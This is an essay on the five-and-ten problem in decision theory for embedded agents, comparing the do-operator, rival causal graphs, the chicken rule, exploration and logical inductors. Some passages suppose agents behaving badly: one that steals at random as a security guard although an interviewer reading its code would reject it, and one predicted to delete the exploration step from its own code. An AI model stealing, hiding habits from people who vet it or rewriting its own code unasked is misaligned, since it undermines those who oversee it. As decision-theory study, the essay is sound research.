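A causal decision theorist can reply that there was never a problem here to solve. Causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein call the academic standard, already tells an agent to choose the act a with the highest value of

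E[U | do(A=a)]

MacDermott and colleagues also condition on anything the agent has observed before it acts. An agent that follows this formula never evaluates an act by what the act would prove or indicate. On this view, the five-and-ten problem shows only that some programmers built agents that use the wrong kind of "if". Soares and Fallenstein point out that statisticians and economists use the same quantity under the name "potential outcomes".

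In their blackmail example, an agent that trades stocks will lose $150 million if a certain scandal breaks. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a demand for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An agent that receives the demand and conditions on its own act expects to lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so it pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, so under do(pay) the probability of a scandal stays the same. Paying only adds a loss of $100 million, and an agent that uses the do-operator refuses.

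Influence diagrams, the graphs that decision analysts use, go further and leave out the decision's equation, which caused the trouble. They have separate kinds of node for decisions, payoffs and everything else (chance nodes). *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* assigns probabilities to the chance nodes but not to the decision nodes. For Everitt and colleagues, a decision node has no equation until an agent selects one. In one of their examples, a system chooses which posts to show a user, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the number of clicks. The opinions and clicks have equations from the start, but the choice of posts gets one only when the system adopts a policy, a rule for choosing posts based on what it observes.

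*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes a policy as the structural function that the decision node lacks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses this convention, so a diagram gives probabilities for all its variables only when combined with the agent's policy.

The influence diagram for the two bills can be as small as A → U, with U := A and no equation for A. Nothing in the diagram makes A=10 false, so the do-operator has no equation to delete. One sets A to each act in turn and compares the payoffs, much as Alexei tries button presses.

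The do-operator gives the right answer for the two bills without artificial doubt about the act, and the order of a proof search makes no difference. But it starts from a model of the world with a gap in place of the agent, and Demski and Garrabrant consider making that gap "most of the work". MacDermott and colleagues deliberately give the decision a probability distribution instead of leaving the node blank. They regard the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory as one about how that distribution should enter the calculation. An agent that can read its own code also has an equation for its act, whether or not its diagram includes one.

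### An act with an equation

Sjölander gives the act an equation and keeps the do-operator. The framework adds two variables to the causal model: M, the agent's own model of the world, and D, the decision theory it follows. D resembles what MacDermott and colleagues call a decision rule variable, which stands for the rule by which an act responds to its causes. If D is causal decision theory and M has the value m, the equation for the act is:

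A := arg max E(U(a); m), taken over the available acts a

U(a) is the payoff after deleting the equation for A and setting A to a. The "; m" means the agent computes the expectation using its own model.

Suppose m contains the equation U := A. Using m, the agent calculates U(5)=5 and U(10)=10, and the equation for the act then returns 10. Anyone who knows D and m can predict this with certainty. Although its act is determined, the agent can still use an intervention to calculate what taking the five would pay, because it deletes the equation for the act only in its model, and that equation still determines the act in the world.

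Sjölander finds a "touch of circularity" in the evidential version of this equation. If the agent's model is correct, the agent's act depends on an expectation conditional on that same act. Sjölander answers that the model exists first, for instance in the agent's mind, and causes the act, and the facts may then turn out to match the model. The causal version avoids this difficulty because U(a) is well defined before A has a value.

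The evidential version also still has the division by zero. Sjölander takes expectations over a population of agents, and if all of them take the five, the evidential expectation for taking the ten has no agents to average over. The causal expectation averages over the whole population.

Sjölander ranks decision theories by the average payoff that would result if a policy-maker got everyone to follow them. He assumes that agents have correct models of the quantities they maximise, and that a decision theory affects the payoff only through the act. Under these assumptions, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to the same act, including evidential decision theory. Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. It tells each agent to maximise its own counterfactual payoff, whereas causal decision theory tells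 each agent to maximise the population's average. These two payoffs are the same for each bill, and both theories recommend taking the ten.

The framework assumes that the agent's model m is correct and does not explain how the agent could obtain it. For the two bills, the payoff equation in m must be right even for acts the agent never takes. Suppose m instead contains "U := 5 if A=5, and 0 otherwise". The do-operator then gives 5 for taking the five and 0 for taking the ten. The agent takes the five, receives five dollars as predicted, and sees nothing that conflicts with its model. Deleting the act's equation removes the vacuous inference but cannot correct a false payoff equation.

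The agent's model also has to represent the act as a single variable. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine would contain transistors and no separate item called "the act". They imagine an agent that might overheat, in a world where some acts need more computation than others. A graph that leaves out the transistors might also leave out the overheating, and they don't think there is an obvious way to draw a better one.

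Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a model's predictions about interventions apply to the world only once someone has determined which real actions correspond to which interventions. Presumably, reaching for the ten counts as do(A=10) only if it changes which bill the agent takes, as the intervention specifies, without changing anything else that affects the payoff. With U := A, the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, but in a rival graph it might also depend on the source code. Nothing in the text of the agent program or the world program indicates which equation to delete.

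## Two causal graphs for one program, and the argument that the problem has moved

The do-operator picks the ten because the graph has an arrow from the act to the payoff, but a graph without that arrow can fit the same two programs. As an illustration, take an agent whose source code, s10, outputs 10, and a world program that pays whatever that code outputs. S is again the agent's code, A its act and U its payoff. Drawing I is the chain S → A → U:

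```
S := s10
A := the output of running S
U := A
```

But the world program runs the agent's code itself to find out what to pay, so one could just as well draw the payoff as an effect of the code. Drawing II has the arrows S → A and S → U, and nothing between the act and the payoff:

```
S := s10
A := the output of running S
U := the output of running S
```

Both sets of equations have the same single solution, A=10 and U=10. The only observable outcome is that the agent takes the ten and collects ten dollars, which fits both graphs.

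Uncertainty about the code doesn't distinguish the two drawings either. Suppose an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to run s10 or s5, the program that returns 5. Both drawings then give a one-half chance that the agent takes ten and gets ten, and a one-half chance that it takes five and gets five. The drawings give different results only when the act differs from the code's output, which never happens when a deterministic program runs without faults.

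### "If I take the five, I get ten dollars" without Löb's theorem

On drawing I, do(A=5) gives a payoff of 5. On drawing II it gives this model:

```
S := s10
A := 5
U := the output of running S
```

The code still outputs 10, so U=10. The agent's conditional about the smaller bill is now "if I take the five, I get ten dollars". Soundness prevented the proof-searching agent from ever acting on a proof of that sentence. Here the sentence follows by substitution, without proof search or Löb's theorem. It isn't vacuous either, because A=5 is true in the altered model. The do-operator removed conditionals that hold only because the agent does not take the act, but this one holds because the graph is missing an arrow.

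With s5 in place of s10, drawing II makes the opposite mistake and undervalues the ten:

| Code | Drawing | Payoff under do(A=5) | Payoff under do(A=10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s10 | I | 5 | 10 |
| s10 | II | 10 | 10 |
| s5 | I | 5 | 10 |
| s5 | II | 5 | 5 |

On drawing II the two bills always tie. A tie is less obviously wrong than "if I take the ten, I get nothing", but it can still lead the agent to take the five. Suppose the agent breaks ties by taking the first bill on its list, and the five comes first. Its code then outputs 5, drawing II values both bills at 5, and the agent takes the five and collects the five dollars it expected. If the ten comes first, the agent takes the ten and collects the ten dollars it expected. The order of the list determines the choice, and the agent sees nothing in either case that conflicts with its graph.

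An agent that is still deciding can't fill in these numbers, because running its own code to the end would mean finishing the decision. The two interventions still tie, because the agent can write x for the unknown output, and both then give x.

### The same program with and without a call to the agent

The original world program mentions A by name, but a call to a program is only shorthand for the program's code, so drawing II is less of a trick than it may look. The forum post *controlling constant programs* points out that one can replace every call to the agent with the agent's full code, and that the world program then contains no element one could call a control variable. Both versions compute the same number in the same way. An arrow from A to U seems obvious in the version with the call, but once the code is pasted in, the reader sees a world program doing its own calculation, and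 drawing II seems at least as natural.

Another post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, gives a rule for finding the dependence from the program's text. Its causal agent evaluates the world program piece by piece and replaces the result of any function that takes too long with an unknown. The payoff becomes an expression in these unknowns, one of which is the agent's own output, and the agent picks the output that maximises the expression. For the two bills, the payoff is "the output of A", so the agent takes the ten.

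Suppose the programmer pastes in a copy of the agent's code and names it B. The payoff becomes "the output of B", which no longer contains the agent's own unknown, so taking either bill gives the same payoff. The discussion under the post relies on this feature. One participant explains that to model a game between two identical players properly, the second player must be a function with the same source code but a different name. Under this rule, the graph depends on what the programmer calls a function. Renaming only some of the calls gives yet another answer. The world program first checks whether A returned 10, then whether A returned 5. If the second check calls B instead, and the code outputs 10, setting A to 5 makes both checks fail and the program returns no payoff.

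*Controlling Constant Programs* uses the term "explicit dependence bias" for trusting the visible call to show everything the agent affects. Its example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. If the world program receives the agent's act as an input and calls the predictor separately, a reader is tempted to think that the agent affects the payoff only through that input. The post recommends substituting all the inputs into the program, ignoring how it was originally divided, and working out every dependence from scratch.

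### The relocation argument

All this suggests that the do-operator has not removed the difficulty, only moved it into the choice of graph. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The do-operator has a meaning only relative to a causal model.
2. The text of the programs, together with logic, does not settle which arrows enter U.
3. An embedded agent starts with the text of the programs and with logic.
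4. So whoever supplies the graph supplies what makes the agent's conditionals right.

A commenter on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a post about how a program can reason about acts it will not take, illustrates much the same trade-off with the claim "if the vase had not been broken, the floor would not have been wet". One approach adds "the vase is not broken" to everything already known, and then needs a special logic to handle the contradiction. Pearl's approach first deletes or edits the facts that conflict with the supposition. This avoids the contradiction, but someone has to decide which facts to edit, and different edits can give different answers. The commenter is happy to treat that choice as design freedom, which seems fair for an engineer who already knows what the system ought to conclude, but is less useful to an agent that has to find out which bill is worth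 more.

### How much the modeller is free to choose

Nobody seriously disputes that the do-operator needs a model. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes right after defining the operator that it exists only for distributions with a specified causal graph. But this doesn't mean that the answer is up to the modeller.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), by contrast, argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that the choice of variables is partly subjective, since no set is uniquely correct. But they hold that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions, and the modeller can in principle check those equations.

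Their example of a careless camper shows how such a check works. The camper will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will leave a campfire burning and start a forest fire. A modeller might use a single variable for the fire, with the values "none", "May" and "June". The equations then imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month, which gets cause and effect backwards. The modeller is free to choose a single variable, but that choice doesn't make the prediction true. Using separate variables for May and June removes the error.

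Much of the concern in the literature over the choice of model is about which event actually caused an outcome, which is a different question. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering, both throws are causes. If we add variables for whose rock hits, only Suzy's throw is a cause. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) stresses how sensitive such verdicts are to the model, and that a story does not make explicit which variables to use. But the two models predict the same results for interventions on the throws: the bottle breaks if either child throws. Drawings I and II have the same variables but predict different results for an intervention, so at least one of them is wrong in any situation where that intervention can be carried out.

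Needing a causal model does not by itself make the agent's conditionals arbitrary. The argument that the problem has moved also depends on the claim that an agent with only text and logic cannot tell which of the two graphs is wrong.

### What text and logic can settle

*Controlling constant programs* takes the opposite view, that the payoff's dependence on the act is already implicit in the program's text and an agent can recover it by proving statements such as "if A returns 10, U returns 10". Such a proof works whether the world program calls A or contains a copy of A's code. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe looks for proofs of the best payoff first, so it takes the ten in either version without drawing a graph.

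Text and logic can be enough to pick the right bill, which limits the relocation argument. But they can't supply the graph, because the recovered statements are material conditionals. Once A takes the ten, "if A returns 5, U returns 10" is as true as the useful conditional. One can also prove in arithmetic that A and U return the same number, but that equation has no direction. It fits drawing I and S → U → A equally well, and in the latter the act is an effect of the payoff.

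The order in which a computer carries out the steps does supply some direction. A world program cannot return the agent's number before computing it, even if the agent's code is pasted in. The run therefore contains an intermediate result that, if changed to 5, would make the program pay 5. If the agent's code runs nowhere else, that result is the obvious candidate for the agent's act, and drawing I follows. But suppose the agent also runs on its own hardware, while the world program runs a second copy to work out the payment. The order of execution then doesn't determine which of the two results is the agent's act. Drawing I is right if A stands for the result inside the world program, and drawing II is right if A stands for the result on the agent's own hardware.

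One could decline to choose and draw both arrows into U. Everitt, Leike and Hutter use a graph of this shape for an agent that is part of its environment. A hidden state, which holds information about the agent that the agent cannot access, affects both the act and what the agent then observes, and the act affects the observation too. If the agent's code plays the part of the hidden state, the payoff for the two bills becomes a function of both code and act:

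| | A=5 | A=10 |
|---|---|---|
| S=s5 | 5 | ? |
| S=s10 | ? | 10 |

The programs' actual runs fill in the two known entries. In Drawing I, each empty cell holds the value of the bill, so s5 with the ten gets 10 and s10 with the five gets 5. In Drawing II, each holds the output of the code, which swaps the two numbers. When an agent asks about the act it won't take, the do-operator returns the number in one of these cells. The larger graph leaves the same question open, because we still have to decide which number belongs there, as we previously had to decide which arrow to draw.

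The five-and-ten problem stipulates that an embedded agent starts with only text and logic, which is a poor description of most agents. A robot has cameras, a history and whatever knowledge its designers built in, and it could collect more evidence by sometimes acting at random or by running experiments. The premise isolates the question of whether complete knowledge of the programs includes knowledge of what the other act would lead to, and the two graphs suggest that it doesn't.

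In practice the modeller usually supplies the graph. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, remark that modellers often assume a causal model of an agent without much justification. Everitt, Leike and Hutter openly do something similar. They give the agent a model of its environment and assume the model is accurate wherever it matters, because they want to study problems of planning rather than of poor modelling.

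### The hand that takes the bill

The best reply to the relocation argument is that drawing II is false in the ordinary case, where the agent's hand picks up one of two banknotes from a table. If somebody jogged the agent's arm so that its hand closed on the five, the agent would leave with five dollars, whatever its code had output. The hand is a physical link between act and payoff, and a graph that omits it makes a false prediction. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) supports this way of thinking with the claim that, if the variables are well chosen and one understands how the system behaves, it should at least be clear what the equations are.

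This seems right, and it means the two drawings are not equally good descriptions of two bills on a table. Drawing II describes a different arrangement, in which a clerk runs a copy of the agent's code and transfers the number of dollars it outputs to the agent's account, without ever looking at the agent's hand. If the code outputs 10 but the hand slips and picks up a worthless piece of paper marked "5", the agent still gets ten dollars. The counterfactual "If my hand took the five, I would get ten" is then true and not spurious.

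But the hand comes from the English story about banknotes. The world program contains no hand or clerk, only an instruction to return whatever the agent's code returns, and that instruction fits both arrangements. Rejecting drawing II requires a physical fact that the program text omits. Under this reply, someone must still add information to the text, though they may not add whatever they like. The reply therefore doesn't refute a milder version of the relocation argument, in which the conditionals are correct because someone knew how the money reaches the agent.

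The reply also assumes that the money reaches the agent through one identifiable hand. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that distributes itself across several machines, where it may be hard to say which part of the world is the act. Copies and predictors cause more trouble, because the payoff then depends partly on other runs of the agent's code, or on predictions of its output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent moves, so a correct map of the physical links has no arrow from the hand to the box. That map doesn't settle the matter, because people disagree about whether an agent should choose by it. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, the five-and-ten problem requires cutting one agent-shaped piece out of the world, while cases with copies or predictors contain several pieces of roughly that shape.

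### Code and output as separate variables

Both drawings have a further defect because they treat the code and its output as two variables. The philosopher David Lewis required that a cause and its effect not be logically related, and Halpern and Hitchcock apply this to causal models by requiring that values of different variables not stand for logically related events. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. Logically, she could not have said it loudly without saying it, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. A model with one variable for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly" would allow an intervention that sets the first to false and the second to true, which nothing could carry out. Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that any careful modeller would break the rule.

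Kenton and colleagues also advise modellers that no value of one variable should exclude a value of another. A graph of an agent that knows its own program breaks this rule. If A means the output of the code, S=s10 excludes A=5, because arithmetic proves that s10 outputs 10. Yet do(A=5) requires S=s10 and A=5 together. Applied strictly, the rule removes almost everything from both graphs, because the payoff is also a program's output, and once the programs are known, arithmetic fixes all their outputs.

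A familiar way to satisfy the rule is to choose other variables. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a train that a switch sends down either a left or a right track before the tracks rejoin. Variables for "the train is on the left track" and "the train is on the right track" are arguably not independent, since the train can't be on both. They suggest using variables for whether each track is blocked instead, since either, both or neither might be. The corresponding change for the two bills is to let A stand for the movement of the hand. Because a motor can fail, it is unusual but possible for the hand of an agent with code s10 to close on the five. The code and the movement are then logically independent, and do(A=5) describes something that could happen.

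This repair is compatible with the reply about the physical hand and has the same limits. The agent's question was about choosing the five, but the repair replaces it with one about a hand that does not follow the code. The difference does not matter for two bills on a table, because the five is worth five dollars however the agent comes to hold it. But if someone else has read the code and acted on it, a slip of the hand and a different choice could lead to different payoffs.

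A modeller could instead avoid the contradiction by leaving the code out of the graph. If drawing I was right, A → U remains. If drawing II was right, the act and the payoff are correlated only because of a common cause that the graph no longer shows. The modeller therefore still has to know which drawing was right. Changing the code together with the act would also avoid the contradiction and would give each bill its proper value in both drawings, but it intervenes on the program instead of the act.

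### The view from outside

People who first hear of the five-and-ten problem rarely doubt the graph. Demski and Garrabrant attribute this confidence to viewing the problem from outside. Someone outside can describe a decision problem, try an agent in it, and replace the agent if it does badly. Before trying any agent, they have already done most of the work of setting up the problem, which is dividing the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. An agent inside the problem cannot observe its functional relationship with the environment.

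*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes letting an agent test copies of itself that always return a fixed number. The results depend on where the hole in the world program is, so someone had to rewrite the program to make the payment depend on the agent it receives as input. If the payment had still depended on the original agent, called by name, and the input had controlled only the movement of the hand, the fixed copies would have tied, as in drawing II, even though the post's method of comparing them would be the same. Another commenter on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* makes the general point that writing something as a function already gives it a causal structure.

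Demski and Garrabrant consider the conclusion that no conditionals about untaken acts are correct and that agents just invent them. They grant that people may be fooling themselves by the way they set up decision problems. But they don't think calling the conditionals subjective explains much, since real agents still manage to choose well. A person who is certain to take the ten may imagine taking the five and think, absurdly, that they would have to be blind to do so. This thought is harmless because the five still looks like a bad idea. A formal agent that takes the five does so because it has a mistaken belief about what would happen if it took the ten.

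At least for plain banknotes, evidence could correct this mistake, though it could not have corrected the original spurious proof. That proof was valid, whereas drawing II makes a false prediction about what happens when the hand doesn't do what the code outputs. If an agent with code s10 once took the five because its hand slipped, it could count its money and reject the drawing. But if its hand always does what its code outputs, it will never get that evidence, however many times it plays.

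## Whether an agent can learn the right conditionals by acting at random

An agent whose hand always follows its code could get the missing evidence by flipping a coin to decide which bill to take. When the coin flip selects the ten, it physically carries out the intervention do(A=10). Normally the act depends on the agent's code, its beliefs and any damage to its hardware. None of these influences an act decided by a coin flip, and the flip affects the payoff only through the act. The average payoff over the rounds in which the flip selected the ten therefore estimates E[U | do(A=10)]. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason.

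Choosing by coin flip also corrects the one-dollar estimate for agents that take the ten only when damaged. If an experimenter flips a coin to decide whether each of many such agents takes the five or the ten, those assigned the ten earn $9.991 on average, the same figure as the do-operator gave.

MacDermott and colleagues describe such a trial as the way to get the numbers that causal decision theory requires. One finds agents similar to oneself, assigns them acts at random, and records what they observe and earn. They add that someone outside the system must make the assignments, so that no predictor could have foreseen them. An embedded agent has no such outsider and must randomize its own acts.

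### Two rules that keep every act possible

Under epsilon-exploration, an agent takes each act with at least some small probability ε, whatever payoff it expects. If ε is one per cent, an agent that believes the ten pays nothing still takes it about once in a hundred rounds, collects ten dollars each time, and soon revises its estimate. Exploration also blocks the spurious proof if the randomness comes from outside the program. The program's text then doesn't determine the act, so arithmetic cannot refute A=10 and the agent cannot vacuously prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing".

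Acting at random can teach an agent the right conditionals only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. An agent that explored on every hundredth round could learn that taking the ten pays ten dollars on those rounds and still believe that it pays nothing on the other ninety-nine. Demski and Garrabrant suggest using the agent's own confidence, instead of a coin flip, to decide when it explores. If the agent is too sure which action it will take, it takes a different one.

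Proof-searching agents have an older version of this, the chicken rule. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published it, and Vladimir Nesov had worked it out earlier that year. The agent has an oracle for what arithmetic proves, and proceeds as follows:

1. If arithmetic proves that the agent does not take some act, it takes that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, it finds a payoff u such that arithmetic proves "if the agent takes this act, it gets u".
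3. It takes the act with the highest u.

Slepnev shows that this agent does well in Newcomb's problem, and the same argument applies to the two bills. Arithmetic proves "if A=10, then U=10" from the text of U. Suppose it also proved "if A=10, then U=0". Since U has only one value, arithmetic would then prove that the agent does not take the ten. Step 1 would make the agent take an act that arithmetic had proved it does not take, so arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic is sound, the spurious conditional therefore has no proof. The agent finds 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and takes the ten.

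If the agent's arithmetic is sound, step 1 never applies and the chicken rule costs nothing, whereas an exploring agent keeps taking the five once in a hundred rounds. *Troll Bridge*, a post that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, nevertheless treats the two rules as the ends of a series of four. An agent can take an act when it proves that it won't, when it gives the act probability zero, when it gives the act a probability below ε, or at random with probability ε. The first rule ensures that the agent's theory allows every act, and the last ensures that its experience includes every act.

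Both rules keep the agent from knowing its own act, whereas the do-operator gives the right answer even to an agent that knows what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying partly because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen also doubts whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. The rule also weakens when probabilities replace proofs. In one framework, a rule of taking any act that has probability zero may raise that probability only to an infinitesimal.

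### Doubt about the situation or the hardware

An agent that is unsure of its situation still needs such a rule. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that in the remaining cases each bill pays its face value. If the agent proves that the ten pays nothing in the five-and-ten problem, it values the ten at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = $0.50 and takes the five. Taking the five makes the proved conditional true, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

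An agent that doubts its hardware has the problem already seen with cosmic rays, because it learns the consequences of damage rather than those of the act. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, an agent always takes the left path only because going right would mean that its circuits were damaged, and it has not considered where the right path leads.

Exploration helps here only if it is common compared with damage. Suppose the reward for going left is 5, and the reward for going right is 10 for a healthy agent and 1 for a damaged one. Damage occurs in one round in a thousand, and a damaged agent always goes right. Without exploration, only damaged agents go right, so the average reward for going right is 1. If healthy agents also go right at random once in a hundred rounds, the average rises to about 9.2. If they do so once in ten thousand rounds, it is only about 1.8, and the agent keeps going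 left. An agent that records which of its moves were random can avoid this distortion by using only those rounds, though it may take a long time to collect enough of them.

*Musings on Exploration* points out that conditioning on an event means dividing by its probability, so a tiny error in the original estimate becomes a large one when the event is rare. A small ε therefore avoids 0/0 but doesn't make the conditional estimate accurate.

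### A market that never tests the ten

The agents discussed so far rely on proofs or averages. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) studies logical inductors, which are reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about long computations or about the reasoner itself, and improve those probabilities over time. One can build a logical inductor as a market in which simple programs called traders bet on claims, and the price of each claim is used as its probability. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities.

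An obvious way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to have it take the act with the highest expected payoff at market prices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out why this fails. Suppose the agent faces the two bills once a day. It takes the five if the market's expected payoff given the five is higher than its expected payoff given the ten, and otherwise takes the ten. Garrabrant's argument then runs:

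1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market.
2. It bets that if the agent takes the five, the payoff is five dollars, and that if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is nothing. Each bet is void if the agent does not take the bill in question.
3. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so they stay near 5 and 0.
4. The agent compares the prices and takes the five.
5. The bet about the five was accurate and the bet about the ten is void, so the trader loses nothing.
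6. The trader has as much money as before and does the same the next day.

The agent takes the five forever, and the market still counts as a logical inductor. The void bet has the same role here as the false antecedent in the spurious proof. This shows only that a logical inductor can behave this badly, and a typical one may not. Making the market assign probability 1 to whatever it has proved would fix the problem for these two bills, since the payoff of the ten follows from the text of U. But inductors are meant for payoffs that the agent can't prove and must estimate from experience.

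Exploration also works here. If the agent takes a bill whenever the market's probability that it will do so is below ε, it eventually takes the ten, and the bet that the ten pays nothing is no longer void. The trader loses money each time this happens, until it can't hold the price down. In the long run the agent takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of days.

### Traps and a troll

*Musings on Exploration* objects that some acts are not worth trying even once, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that never stops exploring will eventually do all of them if it can. The post predicts that a capable agent will remove the exploration step from its own code and explore only when the information seems worth the risk. That works for an agent with sensible expectations, but an agent that is sure it would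 get nothing by taking the ten has no reason to test that belief.

A commenter replies that most of the exploration can happen in simulation rather than in the agent's own lifetime. A large agent can simulate a slightly smaller one that faces the same two bills, and learn from its random choices what taking the ten yields. Exploration could then help with a choice that comes up only once, but each agent in the series of simulations would still have some chance of exploring disastrously.

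*Troll Bridge* presents another problem for the chicken rule. An agent can cross a bridge for 10 or stay put for 0. It crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and otherwise takes the option with the higher expected payoff. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if and only if the agent crosses because of the probability-zero clause. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10 but crosses anyway. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, so it crossed because of the clause, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing pays −10. It therefore stays put, however unlikely it thought the explosion was. A version that explores and learns can cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

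The chicken rule is needed to block one kind of spurious proof, but in Eisenstat's example it causes another. *Musings on Exploration* calls the bridge an unfair test, because the troll punishes the random trials from which an agent learns what causes what. That seems a good defence of exploration as a method of learning, since no experimenter can learn from trials that someone sabotages. It is a weaker defence of the chicken rule, which was meant to give the agent sensible conditionals without any trials.

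### The security guard who steals once

Even when nobody sabotages the trial, a random act can have different consequences from the same act done as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A random theft may go well, because the interviewer can't predict it or doesn't think a single anomaly deserves punishment. If the agent concludes that stealing has good results and makes a habit of it, the interviewer will see the habit in its code and reject the agent.

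Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a more ordinary example. A self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. This trial may well favour careful driving. But once many self-driving cars drive carefully and people know it, other drivers cut them off, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

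The paper also proves that if an agent learns the average payoff of each act, never stops exploring and comes to prefer the act with the highest average, then any policy it settles on must meet a condition. Every act the agent still takes must be the best one given that others expect that policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets 10 and an agent that always takes both gets 5. But whatever the predictor expects, taking both boxes adds 5. The agent can therefore settle only on taking both, and gets 5. Without endless exploration, it could also have settled on taking one box.

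Garrabrant builds the same difficulty into the daily choice between the bills. Besides the bill, the agent now receives $100 times the probability the market assigned to its taking the five. If that probability is 99 per cent, taking the five pays 5 + 99 = $104. If it is 1 per cent, taking the ten pays 10 + 1 = $11. Each day the market sets the probability before the agent acts, so exploration correctly shows that taking the ten pays $5 more than taking the five. The agent learns to take the ten and earns about $11 a day.

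Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee every exploratory act. Each day the agent sees a random bit, 0 or 1, before it chooses. On days when the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 if a powerful predictor, which cannot see the bit, expects it to take the five on days when the bit is 0. The best plan is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1, which pays $5 and $110, or $57.50 on average. But when the agent sees a 0 it cannot get the bonus, and when it sees a 1 it cannot change what it would have done on 0, so it takes the ten both times and gets $10. To follow the better plan, it would have to choose as if it had not yet seen the bit. Nobody knows how to make a logical inductor do this, because it has no fixed prior to return to.

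### Which copies share the coin

MacDermott and colleagues require a randomised trial to use assignments that no predictor could foresee. This condition now looks like more than a technicality, because it ensures that the trial measures what an act does when it comes as a surprise. A causal decision theorist wants exactly that measurement, and it makes theft look attractive to the would-be security guard.

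Oesterheld and colleagues build a learner whose experiments a predictor can foresee. They agree that randomising would repair the inductor-based agent, but they don't think rationality should require it. Their agent considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of what was promised. The theory assigns no reward to acts the agent doesn't take. Whenever the agent tests the hypothesis "take the ten and get ten dollars", it gets the ten dollars. It must therefore come to expect at least ten dollars, which it can earn only by almost always taking the ten.

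This agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Its tests are part of its program, so a predictor that runs the program foresees them and fills the box. Bell and colleagues' learner acts on random numbers that the predictor can't foresee, and it can't settle on taking one box. Both learners try the same two acts and record the payoffs correctly. They differ in whether the predictor's forecast changes with the act, which the experimental set-up determines before the agent collects any data.

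Slepnev made much the same point in 2012, in the comments on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. A commenter had proposed giving the agent a small chance of changing its mind, which would eliminate the wrong proofs. Slepnev asked how many independent random sources the world would then contain. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent. If both runs use the same source, they always choose alike, so the agent gets the million whenever it takes one box. But giving both runs the same source already tells the agent where its copies are. If each run has its own source, the agent's random exceptions reveal nothing about the original logical question of how the copy's usual choice depends on the agent's.

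Nesov had run into this the year before, in the discussion of the halting-oracle post. Nesov first hoped that the chicken rule would yield a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the proof system can't analyze. But the replacement requires first finding every instance of the agent in the world, and anyone who can do that has already solved the problem.

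The same question arises in the two-bill problem with the clerk who runs a second copy of the agent's code. If the agent and the copy share a coin, the payoff changes whenever the act does, and the agent's records fit the graph with an arrow from act to payoff. If they use separate coins, an agent that usually takes the five nearly always receives five dollars, even when its own coin picks the ten, so its records fit the graph without that arrow.

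The commenter answered that there is no choice to make, because every real machine has a little noise that is independent of the noise in other machines. This seems right for noise in the circuits, and it favours separate coins. But a program can also compute its random-looking numbers from its own code and inputs, as an agent does if it explores whenever its confidence is too high. Exact copies with the same inputs then compute the same numbers and explore at the same moments. The programmer's choice between circuit noise and computed numbers therefore also determines which of the two graphs the agent will learn.

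## Whether experiments can fix the graph and find the decision node

An agent can test its actions by choosing them at random, but it can't change how the world responds to them. An outside experimenter can do both. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues use such experiments to infer a system's causal graph and identify which of its variables are decisions. Their method is the most developed reply to the charge that modellers assume their graphs.

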